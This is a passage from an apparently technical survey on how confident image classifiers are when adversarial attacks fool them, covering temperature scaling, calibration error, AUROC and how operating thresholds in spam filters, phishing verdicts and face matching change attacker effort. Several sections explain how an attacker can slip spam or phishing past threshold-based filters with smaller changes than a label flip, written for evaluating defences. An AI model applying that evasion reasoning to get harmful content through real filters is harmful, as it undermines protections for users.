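Here $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the class's logit, computed over correctly classified training images. If the percentiles are 14 and 20 and $k$ is 3, the limit is 38. With $k=3$, the rule wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the five models tested. Values of $k$ between 2.2 and 4.9 produced no false alarms, but the researchers picked those values by checking the test images too, so new images might still trigger some.

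Using these limits, the researchers report that the rule covers 26% of the "adversarial space" on handwritten digits, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. To calculate this coverage, they found the adversarial example with the highest logit for each class and measured what fraction of the range from zero to that logit lies above the limit. The percentages are therefore not detection rates. A few extreme examples can make the fraction large even if most attacks stop well below the limit, and a minimal-perturbation attack does not need to reach the limit to succeed.

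Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rule can add a constraint that keeps the logits below the limit. They propose the rule as a first check that takes little computation, to be used before a more complex defence, and argue that it at least narrows the attacker's options.

A limit on the highest logit would cost the attacker very little confidence, because confidence depends on the differences between logits. If the other 999 classes had logits of 0, a "radio" logit of 12 would give 99.4% confidence, and a logit of 23, which a genuine image reached, would give 99.99999%. The other logits won't all be 0 in a real network, but an attacker can lower them as well as raising the "radio" logit. The limit therefore excludes carelessly over-optimised examples but still allows confident errors.

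### Temperature changes the confidence and leaves the label alone

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take a two-class output with a logit gap of 4.595:

| Temperature | Gap after division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.595 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.298 | 91% |
| 4 | 1.149 | 76% |

As with distillation in the previous section, rescaling the logits doesn't change the decision boundary, the smallest perturbation that reaches it, or the label predicted for any input. But the classifier makes the same error on the same image with 99% confidence at one temperature and 76% at another.

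The raw confidences of two models can't be compared, because scaling a model's logits changes its confidence without changing its predictions. If one team reports that its model's adversarial errors average 76% confidence and another reports 99%, the second model might be a copy of the first with every logit multiplied by four. It would make the same mistakes at the same distances from the original inputs. Raw logit gaps can't be compared either, since they grow by the same factor.

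With more than two classes, temperature can change which of two errors has higher confidence. The first two outputs in the table of ten-class examples both have 60% confidence at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 29% and the second to 55%, while at 0.5 they rise to 95% and 69%. A tester therefore needs a principled way to choose the temperature.

The usual way to choose the temperature $T$ comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They use the $T$ that gives the true labels the highest likelihood on examples the network did not train on. This brings the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends this step especially when comparing models, because differences in their overall level of confidence can hide other differences.

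A tester can also divide each error's logit gap, the difference between its top two logits, by the model's median gap on clean, correctly classified images. This ratio doesn't depend on the temperature or any other scaling of the logits. A ratio of 0.05 means that the model's gap on the error was 5% of its median gap on those clean images.

### Calibration error and overconfidence

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. As Guo and colleagues define it, the tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and computes

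$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 20 in a bin with 60% confidence and 70% accuracy. The ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points. The first bin is too confident and the second not confident enough, but the formula adds the two discrepancies without regard to direction.

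Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Neither network's accuracy changed, because temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels.

Overconfidence, as used here, is the mean confidence on wrong predictions:

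$$\text{OC} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \hat{p}_i$$

where $E$ is the set of misclassified inputs and $\hat{p}_i$ the confidence of each prediction. Many papers use the word more loosely, for any model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy.

Overconfidence is a more direct measure than ECE of how sure a classifier is when an attack fools it. If an attack succeeds on every input, the accuracy in every bin is zero, and ECE equals the mean confidence. A minimal-perturbation attack whose errors average 51% confidence would then give an ECE of 51%, far worse than any clean figure Guo and colleagues report. Most of that increase reflects the loss of accuracy, so a large ECE under attack doesn't by itself mean that the errors were confident.

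*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 had a mean confidence of 63.8% on its wrong predictions under a 100-step PGD attack. Adding a module that amplifies some of the network's internal signals raised this to 87.2%, and using the module to attenuate them lowered it to 43.8%. The attenuated version is preferable if a system acts on the raw confidence. But amplification and attenuation may change the scale of the logits, so the three versions need separate calibration before anyone can conclude that for one of them, its confidence better indicates its errors.

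### Why clean calibration does not carry over to attacks

Calibration describes an average over a particular mix of inputs. If a calibrated classifier makes 10,000 predictions at 99% confidence on clean images, about 100 of them are wrong. If an attacker alters all 10,000 images so that the classifier mislabels them at 99% confidence, accuracy at that confidence falls from 99% to zero, although the network and its temperature haven't changed. Guo and colleagues state that their method assumes the calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

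Changing the temperature can't fix this. In the linear model of the previous section, an attacker who moves the input twice the distance to the boundary gives the wrong class the same lead that the right class had originally. With two classes, the clean prediction and the error then have the same confidence at any temperature, so a temperature that lowers one also lowers the other.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that calibration usually worsens under attack, but their results differ on whether the classifier becomes more or less certain. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. On CIFAR-10, when the attack changed no pixel value by more than 1/255, CLIP could be less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. The same trend appeared on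 several other datasets.

The uncertainty measure has two parts. One reflects how the probability is spread over the classes, much as entropy does. The other falls as the total evidence across all classes rises, and the evidence for each class grows exponentially with its logit. This second part depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Using that level makes more sense for CLIP than for most classifiers, because CLIP's logits are rescaled similarities with a fixed range, so adding 10 to all of them would change their meaning. But because the measure includes this second part, the finding doesn't show whether CLIP's softmax confidence rose, or by how much.

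Lu and colleagues also trained CLIP on attacked images while penalising differences between its uncertainty on the clean and attacked versions. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy rose from 0.5% to 30.6% under AutoAttack but fell from 64.5% to 54.2% on clean images. In a test with a budget of 2/255, the resulting model had a lower ECE than the other defended versions of CLIP they compared.

*AEGIS* (2026) reports the opposite result for a classifier designed to estimate its own uncertainty. Entropy and calibration error both rose on attacked inputs. A higher average entropy helps a system that looks for doubtful outputs, but a minority of errors can still be very confident. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images became confidently wrong under attack. Its ECE was about 0.24 or 0.25, depending on which part of the image the attack changed. In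 one of these tests, the share of fake images it accepted as real rose from 1% to 36%.

The problem also affects confidence stated in words, not only softmax outputs. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks in most cases increased the calibration error of GPT-4's stated confidence. Other attacks distort confidence without changing the predicted label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) showed this for images in *Calibration Attacks*, and *The Confidence Trap* (2026) showed it for networks that classify nodes in a graph.

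Can anyone put a limit on how bad calibration will get? Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, attempt this for medical images. For each confidence bin $k$ and every change of L2 size at most $R$, they propose the bound

$$|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k| \le \text{Cal}_k + \epsilon_k + L_k R$$

$\text{Cal}_k$ is the bin's calibration error on clean data, and $\epsilon_k$ allows for the limited number of images. $L_k$ is the fastest rate at which confidence changes for images in the bin, estimated from the gradient at each clean image. In tests on vision transformers, a type of image network, with $R = 0.1$, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled the calibration images, and less often when they did not.

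The bound fails in up to a tenth of bins, so it is an estimate rather than a guarantee. The gradient shows how confidence changes right next to the clean image. For a very confident prediction, saturation makes confidence almost flat there, even if it drops steeply a little further away. The bound is also loose. For the two smaller transformers, it differed from the measured calibration error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fillioux and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory first step.

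### When miscalibration looks like robustness

Extreme confidence can also make an attack fail, which makes the model look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) demonstrated this with classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The attacks replace words or characters and measure how the classifier's probabilities change. If the classifier gives its predicted class a probability near 1 for almost every input, nearly all the candidate edits appear to have no effect, and the search has little to guide it.

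In the clearest test, the researchers took an ordinary classifier and used a very low temperature to inflate its confidence. This changed none of its labels, so every adversarial example for the original still worked against the inflated version. Under an attack called Textfooler, however, the measured accuracy tripled:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Textfooler | After temperature correction |
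|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | not applied |
| Same classifier, confidence inflated | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Trained with a method called DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, unintentionally inflates a model's confidence. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that normalises gradients during training, which left the model with an average confidence of 99.97% on clean reviews. Adding the same step to other training methods also produced a false gain in robustness.

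To expose the illusion, the tester fits a temperature on clean validation data, divides the classifier's logits by it, and attacks this softened copy. The tester then runs the resulting examples through the original classifier. Both versions give the same label to any input, so an example that fools the copy also fools the original.

Fitting the temperature on clean data worked less well when the researchers made the classifier extremely *under*confident, with every probability close to 50%. This correction lowered the classifier's accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack only from 32.2% to 31.5%. The researchers then searched for the temperature that made the attack most successful on validation data, and accuracy fell to 22.0%, close to the ordinary classifier's 20.1%. That search requires many more queries, which would make an attack on an online service easier to notice.

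Image researchers had met the same problem earlier. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and in a two-class model that gradient is proportional to one minus the true class's probability. With a logit gap of 10, this factor is about 0.00005. If the logits are 100 times larger, it is about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer stores as zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) shows that a model's accuracy under PGD changes markedly when its logits are multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), multiplying the logits by 10 during the attack got past a defence that had looked robust under standard PGD.

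Attacks can avoid the problem by working with logits directly. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, uses a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so any common factor cancels. Croce and Hein prove that their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack returns the same adversarial example however the logits are scaled. Rescaling the logits therefore doesn't change the distance such an attack finds, although the confidence at the point where it stops still depends on the temperature.

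A model that withstands attacks after a temperature correction isn't necessarily robust. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports attacks on its own defended model with the logits multiplied by 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The model's accuracy did not consistently fall as the factor grew, but AutoAttack reduced it more than any of the rescaled attacks did.

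## Building and reading the distribution of confidence

An attack on a thousand images can produce a thousand wrong labels, each with its own confidence, and papers often reduce these confidences to an average. An average of 75% could come from errors that are all close to 75%, or from equal numbers at 50% and 100%. A system that acts only on predictions with confidence above 90% would accept none of the errors in the first case and half in the second.

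### The procedure

A tester who wants the whole distribution can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the inputs before running the attack. Save the classifier's label and logits for each one, and set aside the inputs it already gets wrong, because the attack didn't cause those errors.
2. Fix the attack, its settings and the budget ε in a stated norm.
3. Attack every remaining input, and save the new label, the new logits and the size of the change. Count the attack as a failure if the label stays right or the change exceeds ε.
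4. Plot the confidence of the wrong labels beside the clean confidence of the same inputs.
5. Report several quantiles of the wrong-label confidence, and the share of attacked inputs that became errors at or above each threshold.

For $N$ attacked inputs, the share in the last step is

$$S(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}(x_i') \neq y_i,\ \ \|x_i'-x_i\|_p \le \epsilon,\ \ \hat{p}(x_i') \ge \tau\right)$$

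where $x_i'$ is the altered input, $\hat{y}$ the predicted label and $\hat{p}$ its confidence. At τ = 0 this is the attack success rate, and it can only fall as τ rises. A minimal-perturbation attack usually runs without a budget, so the tester applies ε afterwards and counts every larger change as a failure.

Leaving failed attacks out of $N$ can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose an attack turns 100 of 1,000 images into errors on one model, 40 of them with confidence above 90%. On a second model, it produces 800 errors, 60 of them above 90%. The first model looks far worse if $N$ counts only errors, since 40% of its errors are above 90% confidence, against 7.5% for the second. But the attacker got a confident error from 4% of all images on the first model and 6% on the second.

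Plotting the failed attacks separately is also useful. An attack that leaves the correct label in place may still lower the classifier's confidence so much that the system no longer acts on the image, which is some attackers' goal.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A minimal-perturbation attack runs on 1,000 images that a ten-class network labels correctly, and it finds an error within the budget for 800 of them. The median confidence of the errors is 54% and the mean is about 60%. A quarter of the errors have confidence below 50%, and the 90th percentile is 86%.

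| Threshold | Clean predictions at or above it | Errors at or above it, as a share of errors | Errors at or above it, as a share of all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% | 75% | 60% |
| 75% | 94% | 17.5% | 14% |
| 90% | 85% | 7.5% | 6% |
| 99% | 64% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Confidence in the typical error is low, which is consistent with the argument for discounting these attacks. But 60 images, or 6% of those attacked, became errors with at least 90% confidence. An attacker who can see the confidence and choose which image to submit would pick one of those 60, so the median is a poor measure of what that attacker can do. A 90% threshold would also hold back 15% of the correct predictions in the clean column.

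The uncertainty in the 6% depends on the number of images. With 60 confident errors in 1,000 images, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 4.7% to 7.6%. With 6 in 100, it runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. Measuring the rate of rare confident errors therefore takes more images than measuring the attack success rate.

### AUROC

Many studies report the overlap between two distributions as one number, the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from moving a threshold through every possible value and plotting the share of one group above it against the share of the other. The area has a simpler meaning. Pick one clean image and one attacked image at random, and let $c$ be the confidence of each. Then

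$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{clean}} > c_{\text{attacked}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{clean}} = c_{\text{attacked}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that the classifier was more confident on every clean image than on any attacked one, and 0.5 means that confidence separated the two groups no better than chance. Below 0.5, the classifier was usually more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one, so a rule that flags images with low confidence would tend to flag the clean ones.

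The same calculation can compare correct and incorrect predictions instead of clean and attacked images. The two comparisons differ because a classifier can still label an attacked image correctly or mislabel a clean one.

A high AUROC does not rule out confident errors. It averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses a particular one. In the invented example, comparing the clean predictions with the errors gives an AUROC of about 0.94, although 6% of the images became confident errors. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, attacks reduced a detector's AUROC for telling AI-generated images from real ones only from 0.997 to 0.938, although the detector then accepted more than a third of the fakes as real.

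### Ordinary and adversarially trained models

The largest comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained models is *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022). Adversarially trained models learn from attacked inputs so that they resist them. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues paired 71 such models from RobustBench, the public ranking, with ordinary models of the same architectures. They measured each model's confidence on clean images, under PGD, and under Squares, a black-box attack that makes random changes within a budget until the label flips.

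On CIFAR-10, the ordinary models were highly confident in their predictions, right or wrong. Under PGD attacks, they were often more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained models were less confident overall, and their mean confidence on wrong predictions was consistently lower than their ordinary counterparts'. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100.

Part of the reversal under PGD may be a selection effect. Ordinary models made very few right predictions under PGD, and the attack may have pushed those images towards the boundary without getting them across, which would lower the models' confidence. Comparing the attacked errors with *clean* right predictions avoids this problem. When Grabinski and colleagues did this, ordinary models' confidence still failed completely to reveal PGD attacks.

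They also published AUROCs for individual CIFAR-10 networks, which show how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

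On clean images, confidence separates correct predictions from errors slightly better for the ordinary networks than for the adversarially trained ones. Under PGD, the ordinary networks tend to be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, while the adversarially trained networks' confidence becomes a good indicator of their errors.

The Squares column is the most relevant to minimal-perturbation attacks. For the ordinary PreActResNet-18, the AUROC is 0.094 under PGD but 0.835 under Squares. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained models overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in their training, which would explain why their advantage over ordinary models shrinks under Squares. This cannot explain the change in the ordinary models, which were not trained on any attack, but a plausible explanation is the stopping rule. PGD continues to perturb the image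 after the label flips, while Squares stops, so many Squares errors should be close to the boundary. However, Squares does not minimize the perturbation, and one of its random changes can move an image well past the boundary, so these results are only indirect evidence about minimal-perturbation attacks.

Adversarial training also reduces the number of errors, which mean confidence over wrong predictions doesn't reflect. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, PGD cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76% to zero, and that of the best adversarially trained model, a wider network, from 68% to 45%. It caused errors on every image the first model had classified correctly, but on only about 35% of those the second had. Even if the two models' errors had been equally confident, the second would have made about a third as many confident errors per image it had classified correctly before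 the attack.

The pairs do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some of the adversarially trained models also used extra training data and none of the ordinary models did. The ImageNet comparison includes only five adversarially trained models, which the researchers consider too few for a general conclusion.

The study's calibration errors need more caution than its AUROCs. Grabinski and colleagues report a mean calibration error on *clean* images of about 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The 0.67 cannot be ECE as the previous section defined it. Most of the ordinary models were about 95% accurate. If such a model averages 98% confidence when it is right, its right predictions add at most 0.95 × 0.02 to its ECE and its wrong predictions add at most 0.05 × 1, for a total of about 0.07.

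The formula they cite raises each gap between confidence and accuracy to a power $p$ and takes the $p$-th root of the average, so a large $p$ gives more weight to the worst gaps. They do not state which $p$ they used, but under the assumptions above it would have to be about 7.5 or more to give 0.67. A large $p$ would not explain their CIFAR-100 results, though. Ordinary models got almost everything wrong under PGD there, so for any $p$ of 1 or more their calibration error should be close to their mean confidence or above it. The reported value is only 0.22, yet the study describes these models as highly confident in their false predictions. The evidence that adversarially trained models are less overconfident is therefore in the confidence plots and the AUROCs, and the 0.67 is not safe to quote as an ordinary calibration error.

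### The 2026 results under PGD

More recent networks show the same reversal. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks from five families. They attacked 500 test images per run with ten steps of PGD in L∞, and repeated the test with three random selections of images for each network. The AUROC for separating clean from attacked images by softmax confidence was:

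| Budget | AUROC | Chance that the attacked image of a random pair is the more confident |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 63% |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 89.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 97.7% |

The last column is calculated from the AUROC and counts a tie as half. At 8/255, the networks gave almost any attacked image higher confidence than almost any clean one. On clean images, the confidence of the same 14 networks separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.920, so good performance on clean errors did not predict performance under attack.

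A system could detect this particular attack at 8/255 by treating extreme confidence as suspicious, since reversing the rule turns 0.023 into 0.977. But an attacker can use a smaller budget or stop earlier. At 2/255, reversing the rule gives only 0.63, and the rule would detect very little if the attacker aimed for the confidence of a typical clean image.

The scale of the logits is unlikely to explain results this far from 0.5. When Kalita and Singh applied temperature scaling to another group of networks, the AUROC for detecting errors on clean images changed by at most 0.001 on each of four datasets. They did not repeat this check under attack.

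A further test on four of the networks used only attacked images to measure how well confidence separated the remaining right predictions from the wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.10 at 4/255 and 0.06 at 8/255. The attack succeeded on 98% of the images at 4/255 and nearly 100% at 8/255, so these figures depend on very few right predictions and may reflect the selection effect described above.

All of these results come from an attack that keeps increasing the loss, but even a fixed-budget attack can leave the classifier uncertain. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, applied the one-step fast gradient sign method to handwritten digits. Before the attack, the entropy of the output was around $10^{-7}$ bits, which is near certainty. For images of the digit 1, it rose to 1.96 bits at a budget of 0.05 and 3.27 bits at 0.2, close to the maximum of 3.32 bits for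 ten classes. At the larger budget, 99.5% of the attacks succeeded.

With an average entropy of 3.27 bits, the average confidence can be at most about 19%, because entropy for a given top probability is highest when the other nine classes share the rest equally. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same method on the same kind of digits, with a slightly larger budget, and their maxout classifier made errors with an average confidence of 97.6%. Since results for the same attack can differ this much, knowing which attack was used tells us little about how confident the errors will be. The difference is also a good reason to ask for the logits of individual images before relying on either result.

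### What is known about minimal-perturbation attacks

Direct measurements of confidence under minimal-perturbation attacks are older and much less detailed. *TREND* (2020) reports that DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 tend to find low-confidence examples, but it does not define "low" or give a distribution.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports the average confidence of adversarial examples made from 100 starting images per network. DeepFool's examples averaged 73% on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 98% of the images, and 80% on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 89%. Both averages are well above 50%, the highest confidence possible when two classes tie. Two targeted versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged more than 99% on handwritten digits. An error at 99% confidence has a logit gap of at least 4.6, so those attacks cannot in general have stopped at the decision boundary.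 Perhaps κ, the logit gap the attack aims for, was set above zero, or the search overshot.

The averages put some limits on the distribution behind them. If a share $s$ of the errors has a confidence above τ, and none can exceed 1, then the mean is at most $s + (1-s)\tau$. Hence

$$s \ge \frac{\text{mean} - \tau}{1-\tau}$$

For DeepFool, at least 47% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet must have had more than 50% confidence. But the share at or above 90% on CIFAR-10 could have been anything from zero to 79%. (The upper limit assumes that every other example had a confidence of 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.) We therefore can't determine from the average whether a system that acts only above 90% would have accepted none of these errors or most of them.

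DeepFool's 73% average seems more likely to come from a last step that often landed well beyond the boundary than from its 2% overshoot alone. The method takes large steps and assumes that the network is linear. In the two-class linear model, the overshoot alone would produce 73% only if the clean logit gap were about 51, which corresponds to a clean confidence that a computer could not distinguish from 1. Either way, these results count against the claim that a minimal-perturbation attack always stops at about 50%.

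### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of the networks above are convolutional, the older kind of image network. Studies of newer architectures have measured neighbouring quantities.

Lu and colleagues came closest in their work on CLIP, where they plotted cumulative distributions of uncertainty for clean and attacked images. The height of each curve at a given value is the share of images with that much uncertainty or less. Where the curve for attacked images is above the one for clean images, a larger share of the attacked images are at least that certain. CLIP labeled at most 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so nearly all the attacked images were errors, and the plot is almost the one that the procedure calls for.

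Two differences remain. Lu and colleagues' measure of uncertainty does not translate into softmax confidence, as the previous section explained. They also ran the attack named after Carlini and Wagner within a fixed budget of 1/255, so it did not search for the smallest change.

For vision transformers, Fillioux and colleagues measured calibration on 11 sets of medical images, using three sizes of network. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD and two closely related methods, all of which work within a perturbation budget. A reader can recover the distribution of confidence in wrong labels from calibration results like these, but needs both the count and the accuracy for each bin. A bin with $|B_m|$ predictions and accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ contains $|B_m|(1-\text{acc}(B_m))$ errors. For example, if the bin from 90% to 100% confidence holds 300 of 1,000 attacked images and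 has an accuracy of 80%, it contains 60 errors, or 6% of all the attacked images.

The literature of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no measured distribution of wrong-label softmax confidence for minimal-perturbation attacks on vision transformers or vision-language models. The older averages are a poor substitute, because the width of the low-confidence region varies between networks and may differ between architectures. Researchers who benchmark minimal-perturbation attacks already compute the altered images and record their distances, so they would only need to save the logits as well to measure this distribution.

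## Finding out what an uncertain error costs the system

The rule that turns a classifier's output into an action determines how much harm an uncertain error does, and the people who deploy the classifier often write that rule. Rekognition, a face-matching service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100. According to AWS, the customer decides whether the faces match, by setting a threshold, asking a person, or both.

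Most such rules follow one of five patterns:

| What the system does | Typical use | Does a low-confidence error do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the top class | Sorting photographs | Yes, as much as a confident error |
| Blocks above a threshold | Spam, malware | Yes, the harmful item gets through |
| Permits above a threshold | Face matching for access | It keeps impostors out but can also refuse genuine users |
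| Refers doubtful cases to a person | Content moderation | It costs review time, and more if the reviewer is wrong |
| Combines outputs over time | Video, driving | Only if the error recurs |

### Acting on the top class

If a system always acts on the top class, the classifier's confidence doesn't affect what the system does, so an attacker gains nothing by pushing an input further past the decision boundary. The distance found by a minimal-perturbation attack is then the right measure of how much the attacker has to change the input.

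A system can work this way even if its maker advises otherwise. AWS recommends a 99% threshold for police work, but a police user of Rekognition told Gizmodo that it did not "utilize a confidence threshold". An unnamed source with knowledge of the setup said the office used the software in cases ranging from theft to homicide. The only safeguard left in such a setup is the judgement of whoever looks at the results. AWS now has a moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations. The example still shows why a tester should ask the operator which threshold is in use instead of relying on the maker's guidance.

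### Blocking above a threshold

Suppose a filter blocks any message to which it assigns a spam probability of 0.9 or more and delivers the rest. A spammer's message scores 0.99. With two classes, the logit gap, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is 4.60 at 0.99, 2.09 at 0.89 and zero at 0.5. Lowering the score to 0.89 therefore takes a logit change of 2.50, while flipping the label takes 4.60. The message can reach the inbox with about 55% of the change needed to flip its label, but a test that counts only flipped labels would record the attack as a failure because the filter still assigns the message a spam probability of 0.89.

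A low-confidence error does full harm here. If the filter labels the message "not spam" with 51% confidence, the spam score is 0.49, far below the level that triggers a block. The spammer would gain nothing from a more confident error, and has already lowered the score more than necessary.

The saving in effort can be proportionally larger than the reduction in logit change, because the spammer can make the most effective edits first. For example, a filter might add up a weight for each word, and a message's six most incriminating words might contribute 1.5, 1.0, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Removing the two heaviest lowers the logit gap by 2.5, which is enough to get the message delivered. Flipping the label would mean removing all six, or three times as many words.

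So a minimal-perturbation attack on a blocking system should search for the smallest change that gets the score under the operating threshold τ:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) < \tau$$

where $s$ is the score for the class that the system blocks. If τ is above 0.5, the usual search for a label flip overstates the attacker's cost. The same applies to a malware detector that blocks a file only when it is fairly sure.

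Spam filters use high thresholds because losing a genuine message is generally worse for the user than seeing an advertisement. Meyer (2005), in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, describes the default settings of SpamBayes, a free spam filter he helped develop. It gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and treats scores from 0.20 to 0.90 as "unsure". Meyer explains that this range is lopsided because of an aversion to false positives, which are genuine messages classified as spam.

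The unsure range also makes evasion harder than it is with a single threshold. If the score behaved like a two-class probability, a spam message scored at 0.99 would need a logit change of 2.40 to escape the spam folder, but 5.98 to get below 0.20 and into the inbox. The second change is 30% larger than the one needed to flip the label, whereas with a single threshold, about half a label flip was enough to reach the inbox. SpamBayes combines statistical tests to produce its score, so these figures are only an illustration. Spammers also didn't need a subtle attack to reach the unsure folder. Meyer notes that SpamBayes did not process images at the time, so messages consisting of a picture had few words to score and generally landed there.

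Commercial filters can also treat the same label differently at different levels of confidence. Microsoft sorts incoming mail in Microsoft 365 into several verdicts, including "phishing" (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money) and "high confidence phishing". By default, it quarantines both. But an attacker whose message drops from the higher verdict to the lower one can still gain in three ways:

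- Recipients can never release high confidence phishing from quarantine themselves. For ordinary phishing, the administrator's policy determines whether they can.
- A sender on the organisation's allowed list bypasses most filtering, but not the filter for high confidence phishing.
- For mail between colleagues, the default settings act only on high confidence phishing.

The last of these matters most if an attacker has taken over an employee's account. If Microsoft's filter rated a message from that account as ordinary phishing, the default settings would still deliver it to a colleague, even though the filter had classified it correctly.

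The verdicts are categories, so the logit arithmetic does not apply to them directly. Microsoft also gives messages a numeric spam confidence level, where 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high confidence spam. Both go to the Junk folder by default, so moving from one to the other changes nothing unless an administrator has set different actions. In *What is the spam confidence level (SCL) in Microsoft 365?*, Chenard claims that the number no longer determines the action in cloud organisations, and advises reading the category in the message header instead. He runs a company in the email business and does not speak for Microsoft, but a tester can check his claim by comparing the headers with where the messages ended up.

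### Permitting above a threshold

An access system has the opposite asymmetry. Suppose a door opens when the match score is at least 0.9, and an impostor's face scores 0.01. Flipping the label at 0.5 takes a logit change of 4.60, but opening the door takes 6.79. A minimal-perturbation attack, which produces a score just over 0.5, therefore does not open the door.

| Threshold | Change that gets a 0.99 spam message down to it | Compared with a label flip | Change that gets a 0.01 impostor up to it | Compared with a label flip |
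|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 100% | 4.60 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 3.21 | 70% | 5.98 | 130% |
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 52% | 6.79 | 148% |
| 0.95 | 1.65 | 36% | 7.54 | 164% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0% | 9.19 | 200% |

In the linear model used earlier for confident errors, distance is proportional to the change in the logit gap, so the percentages also apply to the size of the perturbation. A threshold of 0.99 doubles the change the impostor needs. This is an improvement, but it does not stop an attacker who can make changes much larger than the minimum.

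AWS's advice on thresholds varies with the use and, to some extent, between its pages. Its service card for face matching gives 95 as an example of a suitably high threshold for identity checks, which some people will try to fool, and 80 for finding family members in holiday videos, where there is less incentive to cheat. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99% wherever accurate matches are important.

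Rekognition's default threshold is 80%, according to an Amazon statement reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon was responding to a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation. The test produced 28 incorrect matches out of 535 without any adversarial perturbation. Amazon objected that 80% was the wrong setting for public safety. A customer who never changes the default uses the threshold meant for general use even when the system controls a door.

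If the similarity score were a probability, raising the threshold from 80 to 99 would increase the logit change the impostor needs by about half, from 5.98 to 9.19. AWS describes the score as a measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, but warns that even 99% does not guarantee a match. A tester would have to measure how the score responds to perturbations before using the table for a real product.

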